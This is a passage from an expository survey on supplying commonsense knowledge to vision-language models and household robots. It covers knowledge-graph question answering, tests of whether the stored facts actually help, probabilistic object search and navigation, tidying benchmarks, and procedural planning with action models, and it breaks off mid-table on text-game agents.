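To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues built a test in which a model gets a riddle and has to find the matching pictures among 50, or the reverse. Random choices scored about 24%, existing models mostly between 30% and 42%, and people about 83%. With riddle training, the larger of their two models improved from 40% to 57% at finding pictures, and from 40% to 55% on riddles whose facts they had kept out of training. The second gain suggests that the model had learned more than a list of facts. But the test used the same riddle format and knowledge base as the training, so familiarity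 must have helped.

OK-VQA is a fairer test for this purpose. It has about 14,000 questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, and its crowd workers didn't write them from ConceptNet. The smaller model improved from 29.5% to 33.1%, and the larger one from 37.6% to 39.3%. (The paper's main table has two of these values the wrong way round, but its text and a second table agree on them.)

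Ye and colleagues tested what the riddles contributed only by varying their proportion in the material. When riddles made up half of the material throughout, the smaller model scored just 30.3%. They didn't try scrambled riddles, such as a picture of milk with a riddle about a camera, so we can't tell whether the model benefited from the facts or from seeing more varied sentences. The riddles also couldn't supply skills that ConceptNet lacks. When asked how many numbers were on an object, for example, people answered 12 and the trained model answered 24.

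Researchers still make training data from triples. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) turned triples from an extended version of ATOMIC into questions and illustrated them with an image generator. The pictures are meant to add what people leave out of text, such as the fact that butter is usually too solid to dip toast into. The resulting system, built on language models with fewer than a billion parameters, outperformed the much larger GPT-4 on text-based commonsense tests.

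A program also removed questions whose answers seemed implausible. It discarded 15% of the questions made from triples, but 24% of the human-written ones from Visual Commonsense Reasoning. The program checked only the text, so it may well have removed good answers that make sense only with the picture.

### A graph inside the model

KRISP keeps the triples as a graph while it answers. Each of about 8,000 entries is a node, and each triple connects two nodes. For every question, each node receives four inputs: whether its name occurs in the question, how confidently the recognition programs detected it in the picture, a vector for the meaning of its name, and a summary of the picture and question from a BERT-based model.

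The nodes then exchange information. In the type of graph network KRISP uses, the standard rule for updating the vector *h*ᵢ of node *i* is

$$h_i'=\sigma\Bigl(W_0h_i+\sum_{r}\sum_{j\in N_r(i)}\frac{1}{|N_r(i)|}\,W_r h_j\Bigr)$$

Here *N*ᵣ(*i*) is the set of nodes that relation *r* connects to node *i*, and σ is a non-linear function. Each relation has its own weights *W*ᵣ for each direction, because "a dog is an animal" doesn't mean the same as "an animal is a dog". In the kitchen example, the "milk" node would be active because the word is in the question. The AtLocation connection would pass some of that activity to "refrigerator", which could then get a high score as an answer. The BERT-based model also scores the possible answers, and KRISP outputs the answer with the highest score from either part.

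Marino and colleagues tested KRISP on OK-VQA against a control that kept the network and all its nodes but connected the nodes at random.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 32.3% |
| Graph network not told what is in the question or picture | 30.3% |
| Random connections | 30.2% |
| No graph network | 29.3% |

The graph network added about three points. With random connections, it still added one point, so that gain came from the network itself, while the other two points depended on the real triples. The full system also gave 780 different correct answers, compared with 719 without the graph, so the triples may have helped with rarer facts.

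The graph supplied answers, but it seems to have helped mainly during training, by improving the model's weights. When Marino and colleagues ignored the graph's answers and used only the BERT-based part of the trained system, it still scored 31.5%, over two points more than the same model trained without the graph.

The benefit of the graph also shrank when the model had learned more from other sources:

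| What the BERT-based part had learned from | Without graph | With graph | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA alone | 21.8% | 26.3% | 4.5 |
| Books and Wikipedia as well | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0 |
| The same, plus captioned pictures | 33.2% | 35.0% | 1.9 |
| The same texts, plus general questions about pictures, with answers | 37.1% | 37.8% | 0.7 |

In the last case, the gain rose to 1.8 points when the graph network had also trained on the general questions. Even so, the overall trend suggests that a knowledge base helps a model less when the model's weights already contain much of the same knowledge.

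### Language models take over as the store

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) took this trend much further in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, using GPT-3 in place of a knowledge base. Their system, PICa, uses a captioning program to describe the picture, then gives GPT-3 the caption, the question and 16 solved examples. In one case, the caption mentions people with umbrellas in the snow, and the question asks for the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. GPT-3 answers "32 degrees", the freezing point in Fahrenheit.

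These are some of the OK-VQA results that Yang and colleagues compare:

| System | Added source of knowledge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptBERT | ConceptNet | 33.7% |
| ViLBERT | None | 35.2% |
| KRISP | Wikipedia and ConceptNet | 38.9% |
| MAVEx | Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images | 39.4% |
| PICa without the picture | GPT-3 | 30.1% |
| PICa | GPT-3 | 48.0% |

PICa beat the best system with a knowledge base by almost nine points, even though it gave GPT-3 only a program's description of each picture. With five captions written by people in place of that description, it reached 53.3%, so some of its errors had come from poor descriptions.

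This was not a controlled comparison between a knowledge base and a model's weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as KRISP, and may have been better at using facts as well as having more of them. PICa also depended heavily on solved examples, scoring only 17.1% without any. For a developer, though, a large language model gave better answers and removed the need for linking, retrieval and pruning.

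Models trained on pictures also contained some of the knowledge in the knowledge bases. Yang and Silberer (2022), in *Are Visual-Linguistic Models Commonsense Knowledge Bases?*, made 13,259 three-choice questions from triples. On questions about typical locations, BERT got 52.4% right, and UNITER, an early model trained on captioned pictures, got 61.5% without seeing any picture. The captions seem to have caused this improvement, because a version of BERT trained further on the captions alone scored 63.7%. On questions about parts and wholes, the pictures may have helped, since UNITER scored 70.9% and the caption-trained BERT scored 68.4%.

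Some systems combined the two approaches. *VLC-BERT* (2023) uses COMET, a language model trained on commonsense triples, to generate statements for each question instead of looking them up. On OK-VQA, it outperformed systems with fixed knowledge bases. A generated statement can fit the situation more closely than a stored one, but if it is wrong, there is no stored triple to correct.

### Does the knowledge itself cause the gain?

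A system may improve when connected to a knowledge base even if it doesn't use the facts in it. Extra parameters, extra training or random noise during training can also help a model. Researchers can test whether the system uses the facts by keeping the connection in place and corrupting them.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with systems that answer text questions using ConceptNet. They trained each system with the original triples, froze its weights and then corrupted the triples before the test. One method swapped relations between triples, so that (child, AtLocation, classroom) might get a relation from an unrelated triple. In another, a program learned which false relations would do the least harm to the system's accuracy. These are the results for MHGRN, one of the two question-answering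 systems:

| Triples during the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph in the system | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Random numbers in place of the graph's output | 52.5% | 65.9% |

On OpenBookQA, a science test, deleting nearly the whole knowledge base lowered the score by less than half a point, so the system evidently used little of it during the test. Training with the graph may still have improved the weights, as it did in KRISP, but this experiment can't show whether the facts were responsible, because Raman and colleagues always trained with the correct triples.

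The result on CommonsenseQA was different. Swapping the relations removed the entire gain, so the system depended on which relation connected two things. But the program's false relations preserved about half of the gain, even though some made no sense to a person. For example, one changed "print is the opposite of handwritten" to "print does not desire handwriting." The system apparently used relation names as signals that had been useful in training, regardless of what they mean to people.

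Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the chains of triples that the system had weighted most heavily when it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, chains from the original ConceptNet scored only about 0.1 for relevance to the question. The raters often disagreed, but such chains are clearly poor explanations. A household robot that displays (milk, AtLocation, refrigerator) as its reason for choosing the fridge may have chosen it for other reasons.

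Fu and colleagues used random knowledge during training as well. They tested five systems on 12 datasets, mostly for tasks such as finding names in a text and classifying them. On one of these datasets, Open Entity, BERT scored 73.6 out of 100 without added knowledge, according to an earlier publication. ERNIE, which adds knowledge to BERT, scored 75.3 with the right entries, 75.4 with randomly chosen ones and 75.1 with pure noise. The results were similar for the other systems. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the knowledge as noise, and that a little noise in training makes a model more robust.

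One answer to this criticism is that the sentences in Fu and colleagues' tests often contain most of the information needed, so even good knowledge adds little. Their main experiments also didn't use commonsense questions or pictures. Marino and colleagues did use pictures and questions that require outside knowledge, and found that real connections beat random ones by two points.

Fu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They replaced detailed facts with short, clean statements about what kind of thing each name refers to, for example that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. On FewRel, a test of recognising relations in sentences, the right statements raised the score from 84.9 to 87.3, while random ones lowered it to 83.4. The content mattered less on Open Entity, where the right statements were still only 0.4 points better than random ones.

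Correct triples contributed to the gains in KRISP and on CommonsenseQA. However, a gain over a model without a knowledge base is not enough to prove that correct triples helped, since the gains on OpenBookQA and Open Entity were large even though the facts hardly mattered.

### Current models and the missing control

Developers now usually put retrieved knowledge into the prompt, which requires no new module and works with models whose weights they can't access. The first results were modest. Fu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sample of questions about relations in sentences. It got 88% right both without triples and with detailed ones from Wikidata, and 92% with the short statements about kinds of things. They did not report a test with random statements in the prompt, so the gain could have come from the change in the prompt's format.

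No published evaluation seems to compare how current VLMs perform with relevant triples, shuffled triples and no triples on the same pictures. The closest evidence comes from tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in which GPT-5 did better with web search. But web pages contain far more than triples do, and the questions that web search helped with were about particular devices, not common sense.

Researchers could run the missing test by giving a VLM a picture of the kitchen and the line "Milk is usually kept in the refrigerator". A current VLM would probably name the refrigerator even without that line. It would probably also do so with a shuffled line, such as "Milk is usually kept in the garage", unless it relied too heavily on the text. The test would reveal more with a fact that no model could have learned from the web, such as that this household keeps its mugs in the drawer under the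 window.

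## Using typical object locations to search and tidy

A robot that knows only that mugs are usually in a cupboard would waste time in a home that keeps them in a drawer. Even in an ordinary home, the triple (mug, AtLocation, cupboard) doesn't specify how likely the mug is to be in the cupboard, where to look if it isn't there, or whether checking the study is worth the time. To guide a search, relational knowledge has to be converted into probabilities that the robot updates as it looks around.

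### From a usual place to a search plan

Suppose the robot starts with a 65% chance that the mug is in the kitchen, 20% for the living room and 15% for the study (all the numbers here are invented). Within the kitchen, it gives 50% to the cupboard and 15% to the dishwasher. It opens the cupboard and sees no mug. If a mug were there, the robot would notice it with probability *d* = 0.9, since bowls might hide it. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability for the cupboard *j* and for every other place *i*:

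$$P(j\mid\text{not seen at }j)=\frac{(1-d)\,P(j)}{1-d\,P(j)},\qquad P(i\mid\text{not seen at }j)=\frac{P(i)}{1-d\,P(j)}$$

The denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so every other place becomes almost twice as likely as before.

| Place | Before | After | Seconds to reach and check | Chance per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 50% | 9% | 45 (to unpack it) | 0.2% |
| Dishwasher | 15% | 27% | 10 | 2.7% |
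| Living room | 20% | 36% | 40 | 0.9% |
| Study | 15% | 27% | 60 | 0.5% |

The living room is now the most likely place, but the robot should open the dishwasher first because the dishwasher is right next to it. *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between keeping the search short and searching the most probable places. Dividing probability by time is only a rule of thumb, because it accounts for only the next step. For example, if the study is behind the living room, one trip could cover both.

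The robot also has to remember that the cupboard was empty. Otherwise the cupboard keeps its 50%, and the robot goes back to it.

### Passing expectations along a graph

*Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) took such expectations from Visual Genome, the collection of described photographs. Its agent searched simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms for 53 kinds of objects. Each kind was a node in a graph, and the researchers linked two nodes if the same relation between them occurred more than three times in the descriptions.

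At every step, each node received a vector for the object's name and a score for how strongly the camera image suggested that object. The nodes then exchanged information through a graph convolution:

$$H^{(l+1)}=f\bigl(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\bigr)$$

*H*⁽ˡ⁾ has one row of numbers per object after *l* rounds. Multiplying it by *Â*, a scaled table of the links, mixes each object's row with those of its neighbours. *W*⁽ˡ⁾ contains trained weights, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. After three rounds, a coffee machine in view can influence a mug up to three links away. The last round produces one number per object, which the agent combines with the camera image and the target's name to choose its next move.

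This formula treats all links alike, whereas KRISP's graph network had separate weights for each relation. Yang and colleagues also tried distinguishing relations such as "on" and "next to", but this didn't improve results, probably because they had too little training data for each relation.

These are the success rates, in percent, when the simulator ended the search as soon as the target was visible and close enough:

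| Rooms | Targets | Random moves | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 37.3 | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| Familiar | New | 27.2 | 48.9 | 59.4 |
| New | Familiar | 36.3 | 49.3 | 56.9 |
| New | New | 41.0 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The graph helped least when the agent had already practised with both the rooms and the targets. The agent had never practised searching for the "new" targets, but the graph still contained their links. When the agent had to decide for itself that it had arrived, success with new rooms and new targets fell to 8.5% with the graph and 5.9% without it.

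To test whether the links themselves mattered, Yang and colleagues scrambled them. They used a measure called success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for detours:

$$\text{SPL}=\text{average of}\;\; s\cdot\frac{d_{\text{shortest}}}{\max(d_{\text{shortest}},\,d_{\text{agent}})}$$

The average runs over all searches. In each search, *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the two distances are the lengths of the shortest path and the agent's path. In new kitchens with new targets, the agent scored 26.1% without a graph, 30.1% with random links and 38.5% with the real ones. About four points of the 12-point gain therefore came from the extra network, and eight from what the links contained. This is stronger evidence that the stored knowledge helps than most of the question-answering systems provided.

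However, the agent had no long-term memory. It saw only the current image and the three before it, so it could easily return to an empty cupboard.

### Adding sound

Sounds can also change the probabilities. If the robot hears water dripping, a sink is probably nearby, and so is a kitchen or bathroom. In *Knowledge-driven Scene Priors for Semantic Audio-Visual Embodied Navigation*, Tatiya, Francis and colleagues (2022) built an agent that reasons from sound to object to room. The agent had to reach an object making a sound in a simulated house, even if the sound stopped on the way.

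The graph links 21 kinds of object and 24 kinds of room, based on which ones occur together in scans of real houses. One graph network starts from a classifier's guess about the sound, and another starts from what the camera shows. The table compares the success rates with those of SAVi, an earlier system without the graph.

| Houses | Sounding objects | SAVi | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 67.2% | 70.2% |
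| Familiar | New | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| New | Familiar | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| New | New | 15.3% | 34.4% |

In the ablations, the graph networks account for only part of the large gains with new objects. With new houses and new objects, adding the two graph networks raised success from 15.3% to 22.9%. The rest of the gain appeared when the agent also learned to estimate how much of the sound arrived directly and how much as echoes, which helps it judge distance. None of these variants used a scrambled graph, so even the increase to 22.9% may not come entirely from the graph's links.

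The "new" houses and objects were new only to the navigation training. Tatiya and colleagues had trained the image classifier on pictures from all 85 houses, and the sound classifier covered all 21 objects.

### Soft rules for exploration

The expectations can come from a language model instead of a graph. *ESC* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) did this with an agent that had no training in navigation. As the agent moves, it draws a map and marks the frontiers, the borders between free space it has seen and space it has not. A detector names the objects and rooms in view. The language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the target is to be near each object or in each room.

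The agent turns these scores into rules. One rule favours a frontier if it is near an object that often occurs with the target, and another opposes a frontier near an object that seldom does. There are similar rules for rooms, and a further rule favours the nearest frontier. The rules are soft, so the agent may break one at a cost. For a rule with two conditions of strength *a* and *b*, and a conclusion of strength *y*, the penalty in its simplest form is

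$$\phi=\max(0,\;a+b-1-y)$$

The agent adds up the penalties, multiplied by a weight for each rule, and chooses the frontier with the lowest total.

Suppose the agent is looking for a mug and must choose between a frontier by a coffee machine and a closer one by a toilet. The language model scores the coffee machine at 0.9 and the toilet at 0.05, and the detector's confidence is 0.8 for the coffee machine and 0.9 for the toilet. Choosing the frontier by the toilet incurs a penalty of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 for ignoring the coffee machine and another of (1 − 0.05) + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85 for the toilet's low score, for a total of 1.55. If the penalty for passing over the nearest frontier is 1, and all the rules have equal weight, the agent goes to the coffee machine because 1 is less than 1.55.

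Zhou and colleagues tested the agent in MP3D and HM3D, two sets of scanned homes, and in RoboTHOR, a set of artificial apartments with mostly small targets. The success rates, in percent, separate the detector from the expectations:

| Version | MP3D | HM3D | RoboTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector, nearest frontier | 7.4 | – | 26.7 |
| Better detector, nearest frontier | 25.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 |
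| Better detector, expectations about objects | 28.3 | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| Better detector, expectations about rooms | 27.8 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Better detector, both | 28.7 | 39.2 | 38.1 |

On MP3D, success almost quadrupled compared with the earlier system, but 18 of the 21 points gained came from the better detector. The expectations about object locations added about three points there and six on HM3D, where they also reduced the share of searches in which the agent never saw the target from 14.3% to 10.6%. Detection errors stayed at about 41%. The choice of language model hardly mattered, since success was 39.0% when ChatGPT supplied the expectations.

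Expectations about nearby objects slightly lowered success in RoboTHOR, where objects are placed more randomly. A prior can help only to the extent that it matches where objects are in the home.

### Map, prior and detector in current systems

Researchers still use HM3D as a main test, but it now has two versions, and scores on them are quite different. Its six target objects are chairs, beds, sofas, potted plants, toilets and televisions. These are easier to see than a mug, and people move them much less often.

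The most successful recent system with a true scene graph is probably *PSG-Nav* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Its graph groups objects that are close together and assigns the groups to rooms. An object can keep several possible labels, for example 70% table and 30% desk. If the object beside it is 80% chair and 20% stool, the combination of table and chair gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. A language model removes implausible combinations, and the system draws three complete versions of the scene from the rest. The language model then compares possible destinations in pairs in each version, and the system favours those that win most often.

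This filter helps to correct the label when the detector mistakes a sofa for a bed. But Chen and colleagues list a bed in a living room as an illogical combination, although it is normal in a one-room flat. There the filter could replace a correct observation with a wrong expectation, as in the tests with unusual pictures.

The system found its target in 66.1% of searches on the first version of HM3D, where ESC had scored 39.2%. Without a module that learns from feedback after each test search, its success rate was 63.5%. *Frontier-as-Token* (Shi and Ding, 2026) achieved almost the same rate, 63.2%, without an object graph. It gives every frontier a permanent number and shows a VLM the camera image, a map and a table of the frontiers' properties.

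In *MarvisNav*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report the highest score of these systems on the second version, 81.2%, compared with 79.1% for Shi and Ding. They report 60.5% on the first version. Their graph contains routes and junctions instead of objects. The system draws the possible routes onto the camera image, marks each with a letter, and colours it to show whether there is unexplored space beyond. A VLM then picks a letter. It can use what it has learned about where the target is usually found, so this information doesn't have to be stored separately.

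Neither of the two leading designs quite combines a scene graph with a VLM, since Chen and colleagues make decisions with a text-only language model and Wang and colleagues don't have an object graph. A scene graph is evidently a good way to organise a search, but it isn't necessary.

Other recent work helps separate the contributions of individual components. *Semantic Evidence Regulation via Relational Bias for Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (2026) describes a system that steers its search toward related objects. *AnyGoal* (2026) compares four detectors in the same system, and *StopWatch* (2026) reports how an agent performs with perfect information about what is in view. The table shows success without and with each component.

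| Component | Comparison | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Related objects attract the search | 65.4% | 74.5% | *Semantic Evidence Regulation* |
| Memory | Routes show what is unexplored | 71.9% | 81.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Memory | Agent remembers failed attempts | 71.3% | 74.5% | *Semantic Evidence Regulation* |
| Map | Objects keep several possible labels | 58.4% | 66.1% | Chen and colleagues |
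| Detector | Best of four, compared with the weakest | 42.0% | 52.4% | *AnyGoal* |
| Detector | Perfect information | 69.6% | 91.6% | *StopWatch* |

The numbers come from different tests, so they can't be added up. They also measure how much a finished system relies on a component, which may differ from what the component would add elsewhere. Still, the prior is clearly useful, and perception has the most room for improvement. With the best detector in *AnyGoal*, the agent stopped at a wrong object in 80.2% of the failures. With the weakest detector, it most often failed because it ran out of steps before it found anything.

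Memory matters about as much as the prior. In *BeliefMapNav* (2025), an agent that relied on its expectations, with no record of what it had seen, kept returning to the same areas, and its success fell by about 8.5%. The form of the memory also matters. When Wang and colleagues described past visits in text instead of marking them on the routes, success was only 73.6%. In one of their examples, a VLM given such a description still rated an explored route above an unexplored one.

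Shi and Ding's system also uses expectations to decide when to stop searching. It adds up evidence for the target over several images and stops when the total passes a threshold. If objects that normally accompany the target are missing, it raises the threshold. This should prevent some false alarms, but it would also make the robot slower to accept a real mug on the edge of the bath.

### Tidying by majority vote

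To tidy up, a robot needs to know where a mug belongs, which may not be where mugs usually are. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked 372 people about both. For 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room, participants sorted the furniture and appliances into places where the object belongs, places where it might lie in an untidy house, and implausible places. Ten people judged each combination of object and room. A place counts as correct if more than half of them said the object belongs there.

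The researchers used the answers to build a test in 14 simulated homes. Each task has seven to ten objects, three to five of which are misplaced. The agent has to find and move the misplaced objects without being told which they are.

A language model alone was of little use for predicting where objects belong. Kant and colleagues asked RoBERTa to fill in the blank in sentences such as "in the kitchen, usually you put the mug in …". On objects reserved for testing, its ranking of places scored 0.42 out of 1, slightly below the 0.46 of a random ranking. When they trained a small network on top of RoBERTa with people's answers about other objects, the score rose to 0.81. Current models would surely do better than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019.

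Kant and colleagues then replaced parts of the agent with perfect versions. These are the shares of objects that ended up in a correct place:

| Knowledge of where things belong | Exploration | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect | Ordinary | 64% | 65% |
| Language model | Perfect | 44% | 32% |
| Language model | Ordinary | 30% | 23% |

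Faulty knowledge hurt performance more than faulty exploration. The simulator supplied the correct names of all objects, so detection errors did not contribute. The complete agent left everything in a correct place in only 1% of the tasks, since one mistake is enough to fail.

But "perfect" here means agreeing with a majority, and on average only about 65% of the participants accepted the places that the perfect agent chose. Agreement between participants was fair to moderate for about 90% of the data, even after the researchers dropped the two most divergent of every ten answers. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicine and packaged food. So even a robot that knew exactly where most people keep things would put many of them where its owner doesn't want them.

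### When the home is unusual

The main objection to general priors is that homes differ, so a robot that follows the average may search in the wrong places and put things away where nobody will find them. Culture could add to the problem, for example where people sleep on mats that they roll up during the day, but the results above only compare individuals and households.

One response is to use the general prior only for objects that most people treat alike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 people where they keep 15 objects and how fixed each object's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes and pillows came out as very fixed, mugs as moderate and chargers as variable. For an object with the rating ρ, the researchers mix a prior for the particular resident with a prior for the population:

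$$p=\alpha\,p_{\text{resident}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{population}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{4.3-\rho}{4.3-3.8}$$

α is limited to values from 0 to 1. An object rated above 4.3 gets only the population's prior, one rated below 3.8 gets only the resident's, and one rated 4.05 gets half of each.

In a blind comparison, participants preferred the personal predictions mainly for objects whose places vary, which supports the idea. The evidence from searches is weaker. The resident's prior comes from a personality questionnaire. Li and colleagues report shorter searches in a simulated home, but the objects there moved according to the predictions of a language model trained on the participants' answers, and a real home might not follow the same pattern.

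Watching the actual home is more direct. A simple way to combine a general prior with observations is to treat the prior as if it were a few earlier sightings. If *p*ᵢ is the prior for place *i*, *k* the number of sightings the prior is worth, and *n*ᵢ the number of real sightings there out of *n*, the new estimate is

$$P(i)=\frac{k\,p_i+n_i}{k+n}$$

Suppose the general prior gives a mug a 50% chance of being in the cupboard and a 2% chance of being in the drawer under the window, and carries as much weight as five sightings. After the robot has seen a mug in the drawer once, the cupboard still leads by 42% to 18%. After three sightings in the drawer and none elsewhere, the drawer leads by 39% to 31%. The robot starts with a sensible guess and can drop it within days. For toothbrushes, the prior could be given more weight.

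Simply counting where objects have been seen goes wrong when routines change. If someone is ill for a week, the mugs may collect beside the bed and then return to the kitchen. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) tests this with a robot that may search up to three rooms for an object and never learns that anyone is ill. It compares a simple rule that keeps every room where the robot has seen an object, language models that keep only written summaries, and language models that can also read the full history of sightings. Keeping past sightings available was what helped the search. If the robot rewrites its summary every night, it can lose what it learned during one illness before the next begins.

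A robot may also need to know whose mug it is looking for. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) describe a robot that infers who owns an object from watching people use it, remembers where it saw the object, and revisits places where its information may be out of date. *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces* also reports better searches in real environments when the robot combines a separate store of typical locations for each home with beliefs it updates as it searches. These results make it plausible that memory can correct a general prior, though long trials in many real homes would be more convincing than simulations and demonstrations.

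To tidy, a robot needs to know where the owner wants objects, which it can't learn just from where it has seen them. If it has found mugs on the study desk ten times, it should look for them there first, but the owner may be asking it to tidy because the mugs are on the desk. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that infer rules from a few examples of where a person wants things and apply them to new objects. With those methods, an owner could put two mugs in the drawer under the window, and the robot could put away the third.

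## Supplying agents with knowledge of how things are done

A robot that has learned where its owner keeps the pan still has to get the pan there. A language model can usually list plausible steps, but each step in a plan must also be possible when the robot reaches it, which depends on the state of the kitchen and on what the earlier steps changed.

### The hot pan as an action model

An action model states these conditions explicitly, using the preconditions and the added and deleted facts of classical planning. For a robot with one arm, the hot-pan task might look like this:

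| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off stove | stove on, cooking over, hand empty | stove off | stove on |
| Wait | stove off, pan hot | pan cool | pan hot |
| Open cupboard | cupboard closed, hand empty | cupboard open | cupboard closed |
| Pick up pan | pan on stove, pan cool, hand empty | pan in hand | pan on stove, hand empty |
| Put pan in cupboard | pan in hand, cupboard open | pan in cupboard, hand empty | pan in hand |

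Suppose the cooking is over, the stove is on with the hot pan on it, the cupboard is closed and the robot's hand is empty. A language model suggests turning off the stove, waiting, picking up the pan, opening the cupboard and putting the pan inside. This sounds right, and a person with two hands could do it. But a program that tracks the facts finds a problem after the third step:

$$s_3=\{\text{cooking over, stove off, pan cool, pan in hand, cupboard closed}\}$$

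$$\text{pre}(\text{open cupboard})=\{\text{cupboard closed, hand empty}\}\not\subseteq s_3$$

Picking up the pan deleted the fact "hand empty", which the next step requires. The plan works if the robot opens the cupboard first.

This check is only as reliable as the action model. If the model's author forgot that opening the cupboard takes an empty hand, the program would approve the plan, and the robot would get stuck in front of the cupboard. Forgetting that the pan must be cool would be worse, because the program would accept a plan without the waiting step, and the robot could carry it out and scorch the shelf.

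The check also depends on facts from the scene. An ordinary camera can show that the cupboard is closed, but not how hot a pan is. The robot has to infer the temperature from the flame, or remember when the flame went out.

Language models can write action models too. *Text2World* (2025) tests this with deliberately general descriptions, from which the model has to infer each action's preconditions and effects. Much of the difficulty lies in inferring this unstated knowledge, because a model that is given the preconditions and effects only has to translate them into symbols.

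### From ConceptNet to a list of steps

Another approach leaves the planning to a language model and supplies commonsense triples as hints. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, did this with a system called PLAN. For a task such as "watch television", it works as follows:

1. Software picks out the nouns and verb phrases in the task and retrieves the ConceptNet triples around them. It keeps relations that matter in a household, such as AtLocation and UsedFor, and drops purely linguistic ones.
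2. It ranks the triples by their ConceptNet weight *w* plus the similarity between the triple's last entry and the task, ŵ = *w* + cos(*v*entry, *v*task). This favours triples that suit the task over those with a high weight in general.
3. Fixed rules turn the triples into instructions. AtLocation, for example, becomes an instruction to go to the object's location. For HasSubevent and HasPrerequisite, the program follows the links further through the graph.
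4. Another language model replaces each instruction with the most similar one from a list of permitted steps, so "please get the remote control" becomes "grab remote control".
5. The main language model receives the task, these instructions and the plan so far, and writes the next step. The program replaces this with a permitted step too, and repeats the process until the plan is long enough or no permitted step is similar enough.

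Lu and colleagues give a causal argument for this design. A language model associates televisions with living rooms, so it may suggest finding the television when the task calls for a book. If the task affects the next step only through the added instructions, such associations should no longer mislead the model. The argument depends on the instructions being independent of the model's training data. This independence is doubtful because ConceptNet draws on public sources such as Wiktionary, and the language model still has to interpret the instructions.

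They tested PLAN on tasks from WikiHow and from RobotHow, a collection of household tasks with programs for a simulated home. They also altered the tasks by changing the starting conditions, requiring a particular step or adding a second task. They call these versions counterfactual, although the changes need not contradict common sense.

Crowd workers rated plans for 50 tasks from each collection on a scale from 1 to 5. "Coverage" is whether the steps are enough to complete the task, and "order" is whether they come in a sensible sequence. These are the RobotHow ratings with GPT-3 as the main language model:

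| Method | Coverage | Order | Coverage, altered tasks | Order, altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (reasoning in words) | 3.26 | 3.18 | 3.45 | 3.58 |
| Zero-shot Planner, an earlier system | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.53 |
| PLAN | 3.72 | 3.70 | 3.67 | 3.56 |

PLAN did best on the original tasks, but its lead shrank on the altered ones. Lu and colleagues report that altering the tasks hurt PLAN much less than the other methods, but in these ratings PLAN is the only method whose scores both fell. Direct comparisons were more favourable to PLAN. On the altered tasks, raters preferred its coverage in 55% of cases and Zero-shot Planner's in 29%.

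The comparison with plain prompting, which gives GPT-3 only the task's name, uses an automatic score for word overlap with a reference plan. On RobotHow, plain prompting scored 0.416, Zero-shot Planner 0.539 and PLAN 0.561. Most of the improvement over plain prompting therefore didn't require ConceptNet. PLAN's score fell to 0.517 without the new ranking, and to 0.536 when GPT-3 received the retrieved concepts without rules first turning them into instructions. Both scores are below Zero-shot Planner's, so the triples gave no advantage over that system when they were selected or phrased less carefully. The experiments didn't include shuffled triples, so they don't measure how much the correct facts contributed.

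The raters also judged the plans by reading them, so a plan could get full marks even if it had a one-armed robot pick up the pan before opening the cupboard.

### What objects are for, in a text game

A text game is a stricter test because it carries out each command and reports the result. One such game, ScienceWorld, has ten locations, 218 kinds of object and school science tasks such as building an electrical circuit. In *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games*, Chhikara, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four agents two types of knowledge. One was affordances, such as that a box can hold things, taken mostly from ConceptNet's UsedFor and CapableOf relations. The other was a memory of the agent's earlier actions, usually only those that had earned points.

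The table shows average scores out of 100 over ten tasks.

| Agent | How the affordances entered | Neither | Affordances | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN, trained by trial and error | Separate encoder | 18.1 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| KG-A2C, which also builds a graph of the game | Triples in that graph | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| RoBERTa, which ranks the possible actions | Further training on questions about object uses | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
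| Swift, a language model that writes the next action | Text in the input | 27.9 | 30.2 | 24.7 | 31.3 |

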